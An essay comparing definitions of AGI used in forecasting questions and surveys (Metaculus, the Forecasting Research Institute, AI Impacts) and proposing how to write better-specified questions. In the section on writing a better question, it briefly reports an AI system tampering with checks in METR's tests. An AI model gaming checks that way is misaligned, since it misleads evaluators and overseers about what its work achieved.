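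Finally, the system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* using the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The time limit restricts the system's experience, as Chollet's definition of intelligence does. But a language model may have read descriptions of every room before it starts, because the requirement doesn't restrict prior knowledge.

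By February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick thought AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, and the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. A new model can very likely do what its predecessors did, but somebody has to demonstrate it, or the developers have to credibly state that it can.

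On ARC-AGI-3, Astra with the adapter used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize took that baseline from about 500 members of the public, counting only those who completed the level. A system that learns unfamiliar games this efficiently might well manage *Montezuma's Revenge*, although the Atari game also requires quick reactions. Laboratories have little reason to test this, so forecasters on Metaculus are partly predicting when someone will run the test.

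The forecast date has moved a good deal. When a user opened the Manifold betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. In November 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 10 November 2027. By mid-2026, forecasters had moved it seven months later, to 23 June 2028, although AI systems had improved a lot in between. In late October 2026, the median was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

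A quarter of the probability was therefore on dates that had already passed. Some of this may come from forecasters who haven't updated their forecasts, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because the question resolves to the day the successful system was first publicly described, even if the judges only recognise its success a year later.

### The stronger Metaculus question

A second question, about the "first general AI system", has harder criteria, which only some humans need to be able to meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, with judges who are told to identify the machine. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, it must average 90% and score at least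 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

The 75% minimum has since been removed. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the wording of March 2026, requires only the 90% average. MMLU covers 57 subjects and gives four possible answers to each question. Under the newer wording, a system could guess at random in one subject, scoring about 25%, and still pass if it averaged 91.2% in the other 56. The minimum was arguably more important than the average for a claim of *general* ability. Forecasts made before and after the change also answer slightly different questions.

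Another weakness of the robotics clause is that a single demonstration is enough. Suppose a robot assembles the car correctly once in twenty attempts on average. A developer who films twenty attempts has a 64% chance of recording at least one success. One demonstration is also enough for the Turing test clause, even though the system must pass "reliably".

In late October 2026, the median forecast for this question was 8 November 2030, about three years later than for the weaker question. A year earlier, the median for this question had been June 2033.

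### The Forecasting Research Institute's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its survey from April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

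"Commercially available" excludes a model that a company doesn't release, so a decision to withhold a dangerous system would delay AGI as defined here. The cost limit excludes a demonstration that took a million dollars of computing to write one contract. The definition fixes human performance at its 2025 level because professionals who use AI would otherwise keep raising the standard.

The word "every" probably affects the date most. Suppose there are 200 such occupations and a system has a 99% chance of meeting the standard in any one of them. If these chances were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of meeting the standard in all 200. The real figure would be higher because the chances are related. A system that can do tax law, for example, can probably do contract law. But a handful of difficult occupations could still delay the date until years after AI had transformed the rest.

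The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on more than half of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. FRI first asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked in which year it would happen if it did. The experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, while the superforecasters' median was 2047.

We can approximately remove the condition by multiplying the 80% chance that AGI happens at all by the 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it happens at all, which gives a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, halfway between the 50% and 75% points, or about 2057. This is a rough figure because it treats the medians as if one person had given them all. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore gives a date about seven years too early.

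Even FRI describes the milestone inconsistently. A footnote defines it as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile but drops the requirement about every occupation. Because a panel vote settles the question, a forecaster has to predict how several hundred people will interpret the definition. One AGI question in FRI's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar helped to write up, also relied on opinion, since it depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

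### From exam papers to economic growth

The Metaculus questions mostly define general AI by tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does too, but more systematically. It counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, at up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

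GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories, so the total is hard to interpret on its own. A future system could score 90 and still remember nothing from one day to the next, which would disqualify it from most jobs. Only a score of 100 rules this out, because it requires full marks in every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose the abilities using a theory of human test scores that may not fit machines.

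Other definitions use tasks instead of tests. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on the share of skilled adults a system outperforms across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. These levels give forecasters several dates to predict, but Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong in the range.

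An occupation combines many tasks and requires a worker to notice which one needs doing. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) instead defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

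Nobody can observe what a company would prefer in a situation it never faces. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog called layoffs a terrible measure because of labour laws, and suggested watching for when spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of payroll. That fraction is observable, but like profits, it changes with prices even when the AI does the same work.

Definitions based on AI's effects differ most from those based on tests. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters sometimes make this measurable with a threshold for economic growth, such as world output growing by 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate. The $100 billion in profits that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on is a similar threshold.

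A system could count as AGI without being transformative. A small group of forecasters on Metaculus expects world output to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, which would be the fastest sustained growth on record but well below 30%. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists other end points that people have in mind when they discuss timelines, including when humans stop contributing to AI research and when human decisions can no longer change the course of events.

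### 2047 or 2116

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

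Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year difference, because respondents were told in both questions to consider only what would be feasible. An occupation consists of a set of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be better at every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

The most likely explanation is that "task" brings to mind something short and well defined, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a teacher with all their responsibilities. Respondents to the occupation question had also just considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* notes that earlier summary charts left out the occupation question, and recommends combining the answers to both. This makes sense if both questions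 describe the same event, but a reader who sees only the combined date won't learn how much it depends on which word the question used.

The dates from the various surveys are far apart:

| Outcome | Who forecast it, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Better than people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
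| Better than most professionals in every non-physical occupation | FRI's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| All occupations automatable | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

These groups included different people, answered at different times and were asked differently worded questions, so we can't attribute all of the spread in their answers to definitions. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 mostly junior forecasters, recruited largely through a newsletter about AI, that used nearly the same "every task" definition. The respondents expected AI to meet that definition much sooner than 2047.

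Comparing answers from the same people removes this difficulty. FRI's experts also predicted when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Their median was 2030, twenty years before the date they gave for another impressive result.

Differences in wording don't always explain differences between forecasts. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This definition requires at least as much ability as FRI's, but the date is more than twenty years earlier. Some of the gap may come from FRI's conditions on price and availability, and some from the METR report on Anthropic, which appeared after FRI's survey. The rest must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

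The record of recent forecasts gives some reason to discount FRI's late dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts underestimated it less. In FRI's own survey, the experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos before the survey closed. But forecasts of software tasks are only indirect evidence about forecasts for every office job.

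### Early answers and late answers

A forecasting question about tests can be settled within days of a model's release, so forecasters soon learn how accurate they were. But a system may meet the criteria without having the ability they were meant to indicate, as the Winograd schemas illustrate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI does far worse on real research work than benchmark trends imply.

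Effects on the world are much harder to fake than test results, since training an AI on leaked questions won't make world output grow by 30%. But these effects depend on more than what the AI can do. If a country lets only licensed doctors prescribe medicine, its doctors will keep their jobs however capable AI becomes, and a forecaster who predicted its abilities correctly but expected it to replace those doctors will get a bad score. Effects also take time to appear, and a question that resolves in 2045 can't help anyone decide in 2027 whose forecasts to trust.

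The AI Impacts questions ask what machines *could* do, so the answers don't depend on law or adoption. But no public record contains those answers, so someone has to judge. Questions about how experts grade paid work without knowing who did it seem a reasonable compromise. They resolve within weeks, and the work resembles what employers want, although organising it is expensive.

### One system, two verdicts

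Suppose that in June 2028 a company releases a system that passes a Turing test, gets 95% on new Winograd schemas, does well on the SAT and explores all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after 40 hours. The developers can show that its training data included only five SAT exams. The system would count as weakly general AI under Metaculus's criteria from the day of the announcement.

The system is not AGI by FRI's definition. It outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in most office occupations, but in auditing it does so on only 70% of the tasks, because it loses track of what the client said in earlier meetings. It is also too expensive. It needs $420 of computing to do an hour of work that costs $60 from a professional, or seven times as much. If its price halves every year, it will fall below the limit of five times the human cost after about six months, but the auditing problem may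 take far longer to fix.

Anna and Ben, two forecasters, both predicted all of this in 2026. They also agreed on what would come next:

| Event | Date both expect |
|---|---|
| One system meets the four Metaculus criteria | 2028 |
| AI outperforms strong professionals in most office occupations | 2028 |
| It does so in every one, at five times the human cost or less | 2035 |
| More than half of FRI's panel agrees that AGI exists | 2037 |
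| World output grows by 30% in a year | 2050 |

A journalist asks Anna and Ben when AGI will arrive. Anna has the Metaculus question in mind and says 2028, while Ben, who answers FRI's surveys, says 2037. They are predicting different outcomes, so no experimental result could favour one of them over the other, but the journalist reports that experts disagree by nine years. A third forecaster, who expects the four criteria to be met in 2037 and everything else much later, would give the same date as Ben but disagree with him about every row of the table.

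### Writing a better question

A question-writer can avoid most of these problems by following a few steps in order. Suppose she wants to know when AI will be able to do many kinds of remote work.

A question writer first describes the outcome without using the word "intelligence". She might ask whether, by 31 December 2028, one AI system will complete at least half of 200 remote projects, ten from each of 20 occupations, to a standard that experienced people in the relevant occupation would accept from a freelancer. The graders see the finished work but don't know whether a person or a machine did it. She also names the organisation that will run the test and publish the result.

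She then excludes known shortcuts. She commissions the projects after the system's release and keeps them private, so the system can't have trained on them. An attempt counts as a failure if the system tampers with the checks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. The same system must attempt all the projects, because a developer could otherwise enter a different specialist system for each occupation.

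She also specifies the resources. The system gets one attempt at each project, with no human help. It must finish within the time the freelancer had and cost no more than the freelancer's fee. It may use any software that an ordinary customer can buy with it. Without that last rule, two honest testers could get different results with the same model, as happened with Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Half of 200 projects could still come from ten occupations, with nothing at all from the others. So she asks for several criteria at once and adds that the system must complete at least three of the ten projects in every occupation. This introduces a problem of its own. A system with a 60% chance of completing any project, whatever the occupation, has a 1.2% chance of completing fewer than three out of ten. Over 20 occupations, the chance that this happens at least once is

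$$1-(1-0.0123)^{20} \approx 22\%$$

so a system that deserves to pass would fail about a fifth of the time through bad luck. With 40 projects per occupation and a minimum of twelve, this would almost never happen, but she would have to pay for 800 projects. The more criteria a question has, the more evidence each one needs.

Her second criterion concerns learning. The system must also play three new games, written after its release, and reach the level of the median human player in the same number of hours. Before anyone runs the tests, she writes down what each combination of results would mean:

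| Projects | New games | What she will conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The system is general enough to expect good work in occupations she didn't test |
| Pass | Fail | It has probably been trained for this kind of work, so she expects success only in similar jobs |
| Fail | Pass | It learns quickly but lacks something that long projects need, such as memory or reliability |
| Fail | Fail | The claim is false for this system |

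In a related pilot survey by METR (2025) and FRI, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress and how society would change, conditional on several hypothetical scenarios. Such forecasts show whether two people disagree about what will happen or about what its effects would be. If Anna expects a pass on the projects to lead to rapid economic growth and Ben doesn't, they can add a separate question about growth with a later date. A long delay between the pass and the growth would then be evidence about laws, prices and firms, and nobody would need to revise their opinion of the machine.
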